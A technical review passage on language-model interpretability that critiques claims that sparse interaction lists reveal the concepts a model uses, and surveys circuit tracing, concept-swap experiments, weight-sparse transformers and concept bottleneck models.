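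The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and strengthens patterns the model already had. That would fit the finding that fine-tuned models react less to changes in formatting. But the researchers' definitions exaggerate the contrast. An interaction counts as lasting only if it stays above the salience threshold at every check, and as new if it drops below once and then returns. Weak interactions near the threshold will therefore tend to be counted as lost or new even if the model hardly changes, while the strongest will tend to last. The strongest interactions are also the most often shared between different networks.

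Another of their tests mostly repeats the finding that the effects in the lost and late groups cancel. They predicted the target token from one group of interactions at a time, and the lasting group gave a lower error than the lost group or the late group. If the effects in a group cancel, their sum is close to zero. As a log-odds, that means a probability of about 50% whatever the text, so the group predicts the token poorly. A more direct test would be to stop fine-tuning when the complex interactions begin to appear, and see whether the model answers new questions better than one trained for longer.

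### Shared concepts or shared text

Models may agree because they train on overlapping text and because better models more closely match how often words actually follow one another. We should expect any good model to favour "line" after "straight".

This explanation is less obvious when words are masked, because the models have had little or no training on text where a "no information" stand-in replaces some of the words. Their agreement on such text extends beyond sentences that both models have seen. But the remaining words still have familiar associations, which could be enough to produce the agreement.

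A pattern can also be both a concept and a text statistic. That "green hand" can mean a beginner is a fact about how people use words. It matters more whether the pattern extends to sentences with words such as "rookie", and perhaps to other languages. Comparing two models on the same prompt can't test this. When researchers changed the text instead, agreement was modest for paraphrases in OPT-1.3B, and most interactions in Qin's study were unstable when only the formatting changed.

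On the present evidence, shared text statistics are the safer explanation for the interactions the models have in common. The models seem to have learned many of the same simple associations between words, and the larger ones apply them more consistently. Comparing them with a much cruder model that only counts short sequences of words in a large body of text could change this assessment. If Qwen3-8B shared far more interactions with LLaMA3-8B than with the crude model, word frequencies alone would be an unlikely explanation.

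Even then, the agreement would concern single predictions and not the inventory of internal features, which could keep growing with size.

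## How much of the sparsity comes from the method

Different models could have similar short lists of interactions because they learned the same word associations. But researchers also analysed the models in much the same way, and several choices in that analysis can shorten a list regardless of what the model does.

Interactions can exactly match the output scores of any function, even one that assigns scores at random, so only their sparsity can be evidence about the model. Qin and colleagues nevertheless offer the exact match as the theoretical reason for regarding interactions as the inference patterns behind a model's answers.

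In the tests on short prompts, researchers calculate the interactions from all the masked versions and then check the short list against those same versions, which leaves none for testing a prediction. Kang and colleagues did better by testing SPEX on masks it hadn't used. For a ten-word text, one could estimate a short list from 512 of the 1,024 masked versions and use it to predict the model's outputs on the other 512. The predictions would fail if those outputs were replaced with lottery numbers.

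### One function, three descriptions

The length of a list depends on the kind of term it uses. The table shows how many AND interactions, OR interactions or Fourier terms (the kind SPEX uses) it takes to describe each of three functions of ten words exactly. The AND and OR counts leave out the constant starting value.

| Score | AND terms | OR terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all ten words are visible, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
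| 1 if any of the ten is visible, otherwise 0 | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
| +1 if an even number are visible, −1 if an odd number are | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 |

Most of the 1,023 AND terms for "any of the ten" are corrections for double counting, as in the film review. For "all ten" in Fourier terms, let $s_i$ be −1 if word $i$ is visible and +1 if it is masked. The score is then

$$\prod_{i=1}^{10}\frac{1-s_i}{2}=\frac{1}{1024}\sum_{T}(-1)^{|T|}\prod_{i\in T}s_i.$$

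Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each of the 1,024 sets $T$, and every term has the same size, 1/1,024.

Whether a function is sparse depends on the type of interaction used to describe it. If a short list of AND interactions describes a model's scores, the scores behave more like a test for whether all of certain words are present than a test for whether an even number of them are. This is a fact about the model, but a narrower one than the claim that it uses few concepts.

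The same example shows how a low average error can mislead. If we dropped all 1,024 Fourier terms and always predicted zero, we would be wrong only on the complete text, so the mean squared error over the 1,024 versions would be about 0.001.

Whether words interact also depends on the scale of the score. Li and Zhang explain the log-odds, but note that other researchers have explained the probability itself or the prediction error. Suppose an answer starts at even odds and each of two words independently triples the odds. The words don't interact on the log-odds scale, but they have an interaction of −0.1 on the probability scale, where the values are 0.5 with neither word, 0.75 with either one alone and 0.9 with both.

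The largest number of words in any one term is the same in all three descriptions in the table, because a term in one description can be rewritten in another using only terms on the same words or a subset of them. So a function with no AND interactions among more than three words also has no OR interactions or Fourier terms among more than three. Ten words form 10 single-word sets, 45 pairs and 120 triples. A function with nothing above pairs therefore needs at most 55 terms plus a constant in any of the three forms, and one with nothing above triples needs at most 175 plus a constant.

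This makes "words mostly act alone or in small groups" a safer conclusion than any particular count. The Shanghai group's results support it, and so do the Berkeley group's, since Kang and colleagues say that the terms they look for usually involve fewer than five inputs. But the equivalence is exact only when the larger interactions are zero. For example, the "all ten" function has a ten-word AND effect of 1, but its ten-word Fourier term is small enough to overlook.

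### What the sparsest split adds

The Shanghai group partly avoids the problem by allowing both AND and OR interactions and choosing the split with the smallest total. "All ten" and "any of the ten" then each take a single term. This is sensible, because a simple rule is poorly described by a list of 1,023 corrections for double counting.

But the extra terms also make the results look sparser than they are. Ten words give 2,046 candidate interactions but only 1,024 scores. Apart from the starting value, the interactions have to satisfy 1,023 equations, and minimising the sum of their absolute values never requires more than 1,023 nonzero terms. At least half of the candidates can therefore be exactly zero for any function, including the lottery numbers.

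The group reports a reduction much larger than half. For nearly every random table of scores, no split gets below 1,023 nonzero terms, so the freedom to choose the split doesn't explain a list of 100. But percentages of "all possible interactions" make the results look about twice as sparse as they should, because there are about twice as many possible interactions as scores. The top 3% of interactions in Qin's tests is about 6% of the number of scores.

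The choice of split also makes the list less definite, as the two extractions from one BERT model showed.

### How small is 50 to 150?

Lou and colleagues report that a prompt with ten maskable words usually has 50 to 150 interactions. That is 2% to 7% of the candidate interactions, or 5% to 15% of the number of scores.

Each interaction also needs a label to identify its words. If a score takes 16 bits to store and a label takes 11, the list takes up between a twelfth and a quarter of the space that the scores do. The list therefore compresses the scores, but loses some accuracy.

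The explanation is not short by ordinary standards, since it has 5 to 15 interactions for every word. If the average interaction has three words, each of the ten words appears, on average, 30 times in a list of 100 interactions.

The range of 50 to 150 is also close to the number of small sets of words. There are 55 single words and pairs, and 175 sets if we include triples. So we might see a count in this range if nearly every pair of words interacted a little and no combination stood out. To rule that out, we need to know which interactions are on the list and how strong they are.

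Longer texts would make the percentages more impressive without making the model any simpler. In a twenty-word text, single words and pairs account for 210 of the million or so possible sets of words, or 0.02%.

### Choosing the words to mask

Lou and colleagues remove articles, prepositions and conjunctions from consideration, pick ten of the remaining words at random, and leave the rest of the prompt visible. The measured effect of a set $S$ then includes its interactions with the background words $B$:

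$$I_{\text{measured}}(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq B}I(S\cup L).$$

In the invented scores for "green hand", the effects were 0.2 for "green", 0.5 for "hand" and 3.8 for the pair. If "hand" is part of the background, "green" has a measured effect of 0.2 + 3.8 = 4.0, and the pair no longer has a separate effect. Treating "green hand" as one phrase also reduces the number of effects, replacing all three with a single effect of 4.5.

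Each AND interaction in the full text contributes to exactly one measured effect or to the starting value. Fixing some words as background or merging words into phrases can therefore shorten the exact list of effects but never lengthen it. A count of 100 covers only the ten chosen words, and the whole prompt may need many more.

Li and Zhang made a similar simplification for images. They masked only labelled parts of the foreground and averaged each effect over versions of the image with the background faded by different amounts. This averaging would have weakened any interaction that depended on a particular background.

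The main reason given for these choices is to limit computation, because every extra word doubles the number of runs. Lou and colleagues argue that a small set of meaningful words is often enough to study the distribution and consistency of interactions. Qin and colleagues tried both shortcuts, choosing informative words and merging related ones, on open-ended tasks. They reached the same conclusions as before, but these concerned stability, not the number of interactions.

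A direct test would use one prompt and raise the number of maskable words from 6 to 14. The claim of sparsity would be much stronger if the list grew roughly in proportion to the number of words than if it grew with the number of pairs or triples.

### What takes the place of a masked word

The baseline can greatly change the number of interactions, even when the network and input stay the same. Suppose a network multiplies ten inputs, each equal to 1. If masking sets an input to 0, the network has one interaction, which involves all ten inputs. If masking sets it to 0.5, each input equals 0.5 plus another 0.5 when it is visible. Multiplying these out gives 1,023 interactions, all of the same size. With a baseline of 0.1, 11 interactions pass the 5% threshold.

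A bad baseline can also create sparsity. If the stand-in for masked words is so disruptive that masking any one of ten words drops the score for "beginner" to its lowest value, the text has a single interaction, among all ten. The list of interactions is then as short as possible, but it reflects the stand-in rather than the expression "green hand".

Language models have no obvious equivalent of zero, so Qin and colleagues used tokens as stand-ins. They used the token for an unknown word in Llama 2 and Mistral models. In most Qwen models they used a token that marks padding or the end of a text, but in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B they used one meant for padding images. Their comparison of Qwen3 models by size therefore uses two different stand-ins.

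They acknowledge that every option has weaknesses. Average or zero values can look like real content, such as grey or black dots in a picture, and blurring an image leaves its coarse features intact. They argue that a special token removes a word's meaning without making the input unnatural. This seems too optimistic, since a padding token in the middle of a sentence is also unnatural.

The Shanghai group has also tried to learn good baselines, in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values on a DNN?* (2023). Ren, Gao and colleagues describe the method as using the sparsity of interactions to define the best baseline. This makes sense in the multiplication example, where a baseline of 0 gives the sparsest interactions because it avoids the artificial ones that other baselines create. But by the same rule, the disruptive stand-in would also count as a good baseline.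 And if researchers choose a baseline because it makes interactions sparse, they can't count the sparsity as independent evidence about the model.

Researchers have found sparse interactions using padding tokens, unknown-word tokens and a "no information" vector as stand-ins, so the result evidently doesn't depend on one peculiar choice. However, these studies used different models and prompts, so we can't tell from them how much the number of interactions changes with the stand-in. Testing several stand-ins on the same prompt would be more informative. One of them could be ordinary words drawn at random, with the scores averaged over many draws.

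### Texts that are mostly gaps

Only 56 of the 1,024 masked versions have two or fewer of the ten words masked, while 672 have four to six masked. Most of the scores that a list has to match therefore come from texts with large gaps, which people rarely give to a chatbot.

The list of AND effects can be short even if the model handles nearly complete sentences in a complicated way, because it might fall back on simple word associations when too many words are missing. Suppose the complicated handling appears only when at least nine of a sentence's ten words are visible. It can then change at most 11 of the 1,023 AND effects, those of the full set and the ten nine-word sets, because the effects of smaller sets depend only on versions of the sentence with fewer than nine words visible.

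Those 11 effects are also the ones researchers are most likely to distrust, because they involve so many words. Distrusting them may be right in general, but here it would mean ignoring what the model does with normal text.

Leaving the other words of the prompt visible reduces this problem. In a thirty-word prompt, two thirds of the words remain even when all ten chosen words are masked. Researchers could check how much of the problem is left by reporting the short list's error separately for versions with one or two words masked.

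### Thresholds and noise

The usual threshold is a percentage of the strongest effect, so one very strong interaction can make the rest look negligible. In the OPT-1.3B example where "straight" had an effect of 9.65, a 5% threshold is 0.48, which would exclude effects that change the odds by as much as 60%.

The plots of sparsity in language models exaggerate the contrast further. Lou and colleagues combine the interactions from 20 prompts, about 41,000 in total, and divide them all by the largest effect in any prompt. Even if each prompt had 150 salient interactions, these would fill only the first 7% of the curve. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also merge 20 samples for each of the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models they plot. But they show that the short list closely matches the model's scores, which is better evidence than the shape of the curve.

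Qin and colleagues tested 16 thresholds from 5% to 20% and found that the ranking of models by stability hardly changed. Mistral-7B-v0.3's average instability was 1.72 at the 5% threshold and 1.78 at 20%, so dropping the weaker interactions didn't make its lists more stable. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, average instability fell only from 1.33 to 1.22. Borderline interactions therefore can't be the main reason that lists change with the formatting of the prompt. These results don't show how many interactions each threshold keeps.

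A stronger argument for the defenders is that noise can hide real sparsity. Suppose the score for "beginner" rises by 4.5 in total, and noise adds 0.045 to the score when an even number of the ten words are visible and subtracts 0.045 when an odd number are. That is 1% of the rise, too little for anyone to notice, but it produces a ten-word AND effect of about 46, ten times the whole rise. The threshold, set at 5% of the largest effect, becomes 2.3. The effects of "green" and "hand" fall below it, while 386 sets of six or more words pass it.

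Kang and colleagues gave up AND interactions for this reason, but they don't dispute the sparsity itself, and call it widely observed in practice.

The Shanghai group adjusts each score by up to 1% to remove noise, so its claim is that some function very close to the model has few interactions. That is good enough for most purposes, but it doesn't establish that the adjustments removed only noise, because the procedure chooses the ones that shorten the list of interactions. A language model gives nearly the same scores when run twice on the same text, so much of this "noise" is probably a stable part of the function it learned. Repeating the extraction with limits of 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 5% would show how much of the sparsity depends on the adjustment.

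### Controls that could separate the model from the method

Li and Zhang's experiments with random labels and noisy inputs tested whether interactions recur, not whether they are sparse. A test of sparsity has to run the same extraction procedure on the model and on something to compare it with.

The easiest comparison is to shuffle the model's 1,024 scores among the masked versions. This keeps the number of words, the range of scores, the threshold and the noise limit, but destroys any connection between words and scores. If the scores are independent random numbers, between 600 and 700 of the 1,023 AND effects should pass the 5% threshold, before any noise removal or OR interactions. Real models would almost certainly have much shorter lists of interactions, which would rule out the idea that the procedure finds sparsity in everything.

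An untrained network of the same design is a stricter baseline, because its scores already change in an orderly way as words are removed, although it has learned nothing about language. In the smaller networks that the Shanghai group followed through training, interactions were at first mostly among medium-sized sets, which suggests that training does matter. For a language model, comparing how many terms each network needs for the same accuracy would be better than using a threshold, because an untrained model's scores may barely change and a relative threshold would magnify tiny differences.

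The most demanding test would be to compare the model with random functions that are equally smooth. We could make one by replacing the model's Fourier coefficients of each order with random numbers that have the same sum of squares. The mean squared change in the score from masking one word, averaged over words, would stay the same, but which combinations of words mattered would be due to chance.

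Such functions could easily have short lists if most of their interactions involved three words or fewer. If the model's list were no shorter than theirs, having few interactions would mean only that words mostly act alone or in small groups. That would be worth knowing about a language model, but it would give us no reason to call the particular combinations on the list its concepts.

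## Whether the model computes with these concepts

Even a list of interactions that passed every control for sparsity would not show how the model arrives at its outputs, because researchers calculate interactions from the output scores alone. For example, a model could complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" by either of two procedures. A two-step procedure finds that Dallas is in Texas, then finds the capital of Texas. A one-step procedure looks up Dallas in a long list that pairs each city with the capital of its state.

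Suppose each procedure adds 5 to the score for "Austin" when "capital" and "Dallas" are both visible, and adds nothing otherwise. Both then give the same score on every masked version, and each has a single interaction, between "capital" and "Dallas", with an effect of 5. If the long list is complete, the procedures also agree on every other city, so masking can't be used to tell them apart, even though only the two-step procedure uses the concept of Texas.

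We have to interfere with the steps to tell the two procedures apart. If we replace Texas with California halfway through the two-step procedure, its answer changes to Sacramento. The one-step procedure has no halfway point where we could make this change.

### Concepts that are easy to read

Finding the concept of Texas in a model's internal activity isn't enough either, because later layers might never use it.

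Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, show how easily concepts can be read from a model's activity. They looked for 175 concepts, including animals, emotions and professions, in four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each concept, they chose 50 example words, ran each word through the model on its own, and recorded only whether each number in the activity was positive or negative. They picked out the numbers whose signs best separated the examples from the rest of the vocabulary, and scored words by how well their signs matched those of the concept. A word from the concept scored higher than a random other word more than 99% of the time. In running text, the figure was 82–96%.

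The method worked about as well on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words before the model's first layer has computed anything. So the method can identify "dog" as an animal from a model's activity even if the model never uses that information.

The models depended on these signs to some extent. Flipping a concept's signs while a model was running lowered the raw scores of the concept's words by 5 to 22 points on average, and flipping unrelated signs had no such effect. But the effect required flipping about 200 to 500 signs, and forcing the signs towards the concept didn't make its words more likely.

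Nalagatla and colleagues needed a different pattern to make a model write about a concept than to detect it. They calculated the pattern for writing from the weights that turn the model's final activity into word scores. How useful each number in the activity was for detecting a concept had almost no relation to how important it was for producing it, with rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.11. A successful detector is therefore little help in identifying which parts of the activity the model uses to produce the concept.

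The same study also searched for concepts without a prepared list and found between 37,000 and 682,000 per model. These counts fit the view that models have a vast inventory of concepts, but two facts favour the view that there is no fixed number to find. The search found fewer than half as many concepts in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, and the total depends on how much two groups of words must overlap before the researchers merge them.

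### Tracing the steps in an ordinary model

A transformer layer usually has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP then processes each token's activity separately. Single neurons are hard to interpret, so in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a more readable substitute for the MLPs.

The substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts what the MLP blocks will output. Each of its features reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and all later ones. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

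$$\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features at layer $\ell'$ and $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ contains what each of them adds at layer $\ell$. The researchers then explain one prediction as follows:

1. Replace all the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and fix the attention pattern (which tokens each token takes information from) as it was in that run. Do the same for the steps that rescale the activity.
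3. Add an error term at every layer and token to make up the difference between the real and predicted outputs.
4. Draw an attribution graph, with a node for each input token, active feature, error term and likely next token. The arrow from node $s$ to feature $t$ has strength $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the activity of $s$ times the weight connecting the two.
5. Remove the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

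After step 3, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is guaranteed, as it was for the full list of interactions, so it isn't evidence of anything. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80% confident.

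For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" strengthen features that favour a D in the right position. Features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for the A and the G. These letter features then strengthen a feature for "DAG", and features for being inside an acronym also help. An interaction among the three words would show that they raise the score together, but not that each supplies a letter.

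A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and one of its cases is the question about Dallas. The model answers it using the two-step procedure, in which features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

Arithmetic is less orderly. When Haiku adds two numbers such as 36 and 59, some features make answers of roughly the right size more likely. Others respond to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and make answers ending in 5 more likely. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. As with the ten-item bill, a list of interactions would show none of these steps.

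### How far the graphs can be trusted

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which might work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the two could differ even if the transcoder had no error on its training data. They therefore suppressed features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but far from perfect. In a broader test, the predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers.

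The number of steps in a graph also depends on the substitute. The researchers asked the model which country goes with Copenhagen. A substitute with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it may hide a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features keep strengthening each other.

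According to the companion paper, the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. One obstacle is the error terms, which have no arrows leading into them, so a path that reaches one can't be traced further back. On a request for malware written with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't find out what led the model to refuse. Even with 30 million features, the transcoder for Haiku had an error of about 22%.

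Another obstacle is that the graph holds the attention pattern fixed. When a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the question but doesn't show why the model picked 1945, because that step happens through attention.

Overall, circuit tracing favours the second view. On average, 235 of the 30 million features were active on a token, and one pruned graph for an acronym had only 55 nodes. But there is also some support for the third view. In a set of twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. The researchers grouped related features by hand to make the graphs readable, so the number of concepts in a published diagram is partly their choice.

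Researchers outside Anthropic can run similar experiments with *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a free software library tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### Swapping a concept that nobody mentioned

If a model answers the Dallas question in two steps, replacing its representation of Texas should change the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) tests this kind of prediction on many questions, using three of Anthropic's Claude models.

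They began by finding a direction in the model's activity for every token in its vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is the one that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say "spider" either immediately or later on. To calculate these directions, they measured how small changes in the activity at one layer affect the final layer:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

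Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. The average is over tokens and 1,000 prompts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the weights that produce the word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The "spider" direction was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

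On 50 two-step questions, swaps like this changed the model's top answer to the one that fits the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer directly. This suggests that the model works out the animal before the number of legs, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the "ant" direction already contains some trace of "6".

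The researchers also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activity. They estimated each intermediate concept separately, from the average activity on prompts that imply it, and split the estimate into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. The word-direction part typically explained only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28%. When they kept the word directions fixed during that second swap, so that the new concept couldn't reappear there, the success rate fell to 6%.

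If the model has a general concept of France, the same swap should work in different questions. Replacing France with China changed the answers about the capital, the language and the continent to those for China. But across 16 kinds of question, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its concepts of them may not match the words.

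### When the model ignores a readable concept

The same study provides the clearest case of a concept that is present but unused. Gurnee's group showed Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages without naming the language they were in, and set it four kinds of task. The name of the language was about equally readable from the model's activity in all of them. For a Spanish passage, they then swapped "Spanish" for "French":

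| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Still correct |

The model kept writing Spanish, so it must represent the language in some other way to continue the passage. Someone who only read the activity would find "Spanish" in all four tasks and might conclude that the model used it in all four.

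To test how much the model relies on these directions in general, the researchers removed the ten strongest at each token, excluding those for words the model was about to say. The heaviest removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

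These experiments are the strongest evidence here that an ordinary language model computes with concepts, and they mostly favour the second view. Out of the model's whole vocabulary, about 25 word directions were typically active at a time. Several directions can represent one idea, so this is not a count of concepts. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were detectable at any point.

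The small set of concepts also explains only part of the model's computation. The word directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activity, and the model can do a lot without them. The method misses concepts that have no single-token name, which could explain some of the failed swaps.

The result is awkward for the first view but doesn't refute it. A few combinations of "legs", "spins" and "webs" may well reproduce the score for "8", but none can include "spider", because it isn't in the prompt.

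### Removing most of the connections

Tracing is hard in ordinary models partly because nearly every neuron connects to everything around it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

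The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they held the rest of the model at its average activity and searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

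One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. Later, an attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark. An opening quotation mark and its type are concepts in a fairly ordinary sense, and the circuit contains every step between them.

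The researchers used a circuit for nested lists to predict a mistake. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is much better evidence than a match on the examples used to find the circuit. It also shows that part of what the model represents is a quantity, which is harder to count as a concept than something either present or absent.

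For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the models larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect them ever to match leading models. They also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

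*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually. This isn't true of ordinary models, which suggests that the unusual training is part of the reason.

To connect the two kinds of model, Gao's group trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with learned conversions between their activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and converted that change into the ordinary model's activity, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. Both results are preliminary, but they suggest that small circuits of concepts exist in ordinary models for at least some simple tasks. They favour the claim, shared by the first two views,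 that few concepts matter at a time, but they aren't evidence about the size of the inventory.

### Models built around named concepts

Researchers can also choose concepts in advance and force a model to use them. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) does this for text classification and generation.

For classification, they asked ChatGPT for concepts relevant to each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. This gave 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. They trained a layer with one neuron per concept, using automatic estimates of how closely each text matched each concept. The score for class $i$ is then

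$$\sum_j W_{ij}A_j+b_i,$$

where $A_j$ is the activity of concept neuron $j$ and $W_{ij}$ is its weight for the class. Everything the classifier uses has to pass through the named neurons, so we can read off exactly how much each one contributes. When the researchers switched off "overpriced", 2,726 restaurant reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate model judged that 79% of them did complain about prices.

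With the original estimates, accuracy was 1 to 5 percentage points lower than an ordinary fine-tuned model's. Sun and colleagues closed nearly all of this gap by using the correct class labels during training to set the estimate for a concept to zero whenever the text belongs to a different class from the concept. A positive review that mentions high prices would therefore score zero for "overpriced". As a result, the neurons may learn to detect the class as well as the concept they are named after.

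Generating text is harder, because a few concepts can't determine the next word. The researchers adapted Llama 3 8B and used each dataset's own labels as the concepts, such as four categories of news or 14 types of encyclopedia entry. They also added a layer of unnamed neurons alongside the concept neurons, and this layer supplies everything else the model needs to write a sentence.

The model can then generate text without using the named concepts. In one version, the concept neurons identified the type of encyclopedia entry with 99% accuracy, but switching on a chosen neuron produced the right type of text only 21% of the time. To prevent this, Sun's group trained a classifier to find the concepts in the unnamed layer, and trained that layer to make the classifier fail. The success rate rose to 76%, while detection accuracy barely changed. The classifier was linear, so the unnamed layer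 might still contain the same information in a nonlinear form.

Sun and colleagues consider the generated text similar in quality to that of an ordinary fine-tuned model. On three of the four datasets, it was somewhat worse by their own measure, perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability. For restaurant reviews, perplexity was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary model, so the average word was about half as probable.

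None of this shows that ordinary models compute with named concepts. Sun and colleagues chose the concepts, trained neurons to match them and adjusted the language model at the same time. An unmodified Llama 3 had no such training and may reach the same answers in a different way, as the one-step procedure does for Dallas.

The classification results show that a few hundred concepts can be enough for a narrow task, as the short lists of interactions for a single image category also suggested. For writing text, the need for an unnamed layer is evidence against a small number of concepts. This need is equally consistent with the second view, in which the layer would hold many more concepts, and with the third, because nobody has shown that what passes through the layer divides into concepts at all.

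## What evidence would establish a concept-based explanation

The three claims about a small number of concepts need different evidence. For each claim, the table gives one result that would support it and one that would refute it. The standard case for the claim about single predictions is a twelve-word prompt. The numbers are proposals, and researchers could choose others, but they should fix them before measuring anything.

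| Claim | Supporting result | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| Few concepts per prediction | On most prompts, fewer than 78 interactions account for 90% of the variation in scores on masked versions not used to choose them. Equally smooth random functions need far more. | Most prompts need several hundred terms for the same accuracy, whichever kind of term researchers use. |
| A small concept inventory | A list of 10,000 concepts preserves nearly all of the model's accuracy, and texts on new subjects add almost nothing to the list. | Each new subject keeps adding concepts that the model's predictions depend on and that separately trained dictionaries share. |
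| A computation that works by detecting concepts | Changing a concept inside the model changes its answers to new questions as predicted. Changing unrelated activity by the same amount doesn't. | The answers stay the same when the concept changes, or change just as much when unrelated activity does. |

A twelve-word text has 78 single words and pairs. A longer list could include all of them, so it wouldn't show that the model picks out particular combinations. The limit of 10,000 is more arbitrary. It is about a thousandth of the number of live features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and a patient person could read through a list of that length.

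Failing to find a short list doesn't refute the first claim if the search is unreliable. With all 4,096 scores for a twelve-word prompt, researchers can find the shortest list of Fourier terms by keeping the largest ones. For AND and OR interactions, they use a procedure that may miss a shorter list. For a thousand-word text, SPEX may miss important combinations.

If the third view is right, equally good dictionaries will keep dividing the same activity into different features, however much data researchers train them on, so the inventory will have no definite size to test.

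### Faithfulness on unseen masks

For single predictions, the most useful measure is the faithfulness score that the Berkeley group uses. *ProxySPEX* gives it as

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\left(\hat v(S)-v(S)\right)^2}{\sum_S\left(v(S)-\bar v\right)^2}.$$

Here $\hat v(S)$ is the score that the short list predicts, and $\bar v$ is the average of the model's real scores $v(S)$. The sums should run over masked versions that researchers set aside before building the list.

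The invented scores for "green" and "hand" illustrate the formula. Four scores are too few to set any aside. Their average is −1.7, and the denominator is 13.78. Dropping the separate effect of "green" makes two predictions wrong by 0.2 each, so $R^2$ is 0.994. Using the two Shapley values instead of interactions makes two predictions wrong by 1.9 each, and $R^2$ falls to 0.48.

$R^2$ measures errors relative to the spread of the scores, so it can mislead when that spread differs between models. If masking moves one model's scores only a tenth as far as another's, the errors for that model must be a tenth as large to give the same $R^2$. A comparison across model sizes should therefore also report the typical error in log-odds.

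### Completeness

A list of concepts for the whole model needs a measure that covers many inputs. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score, which works as follows:

1. Run the network up to a chosen layer on many inputs.
2. Measure how strongly the activity points in each concept's direction, and set values below a cut-off to zero.
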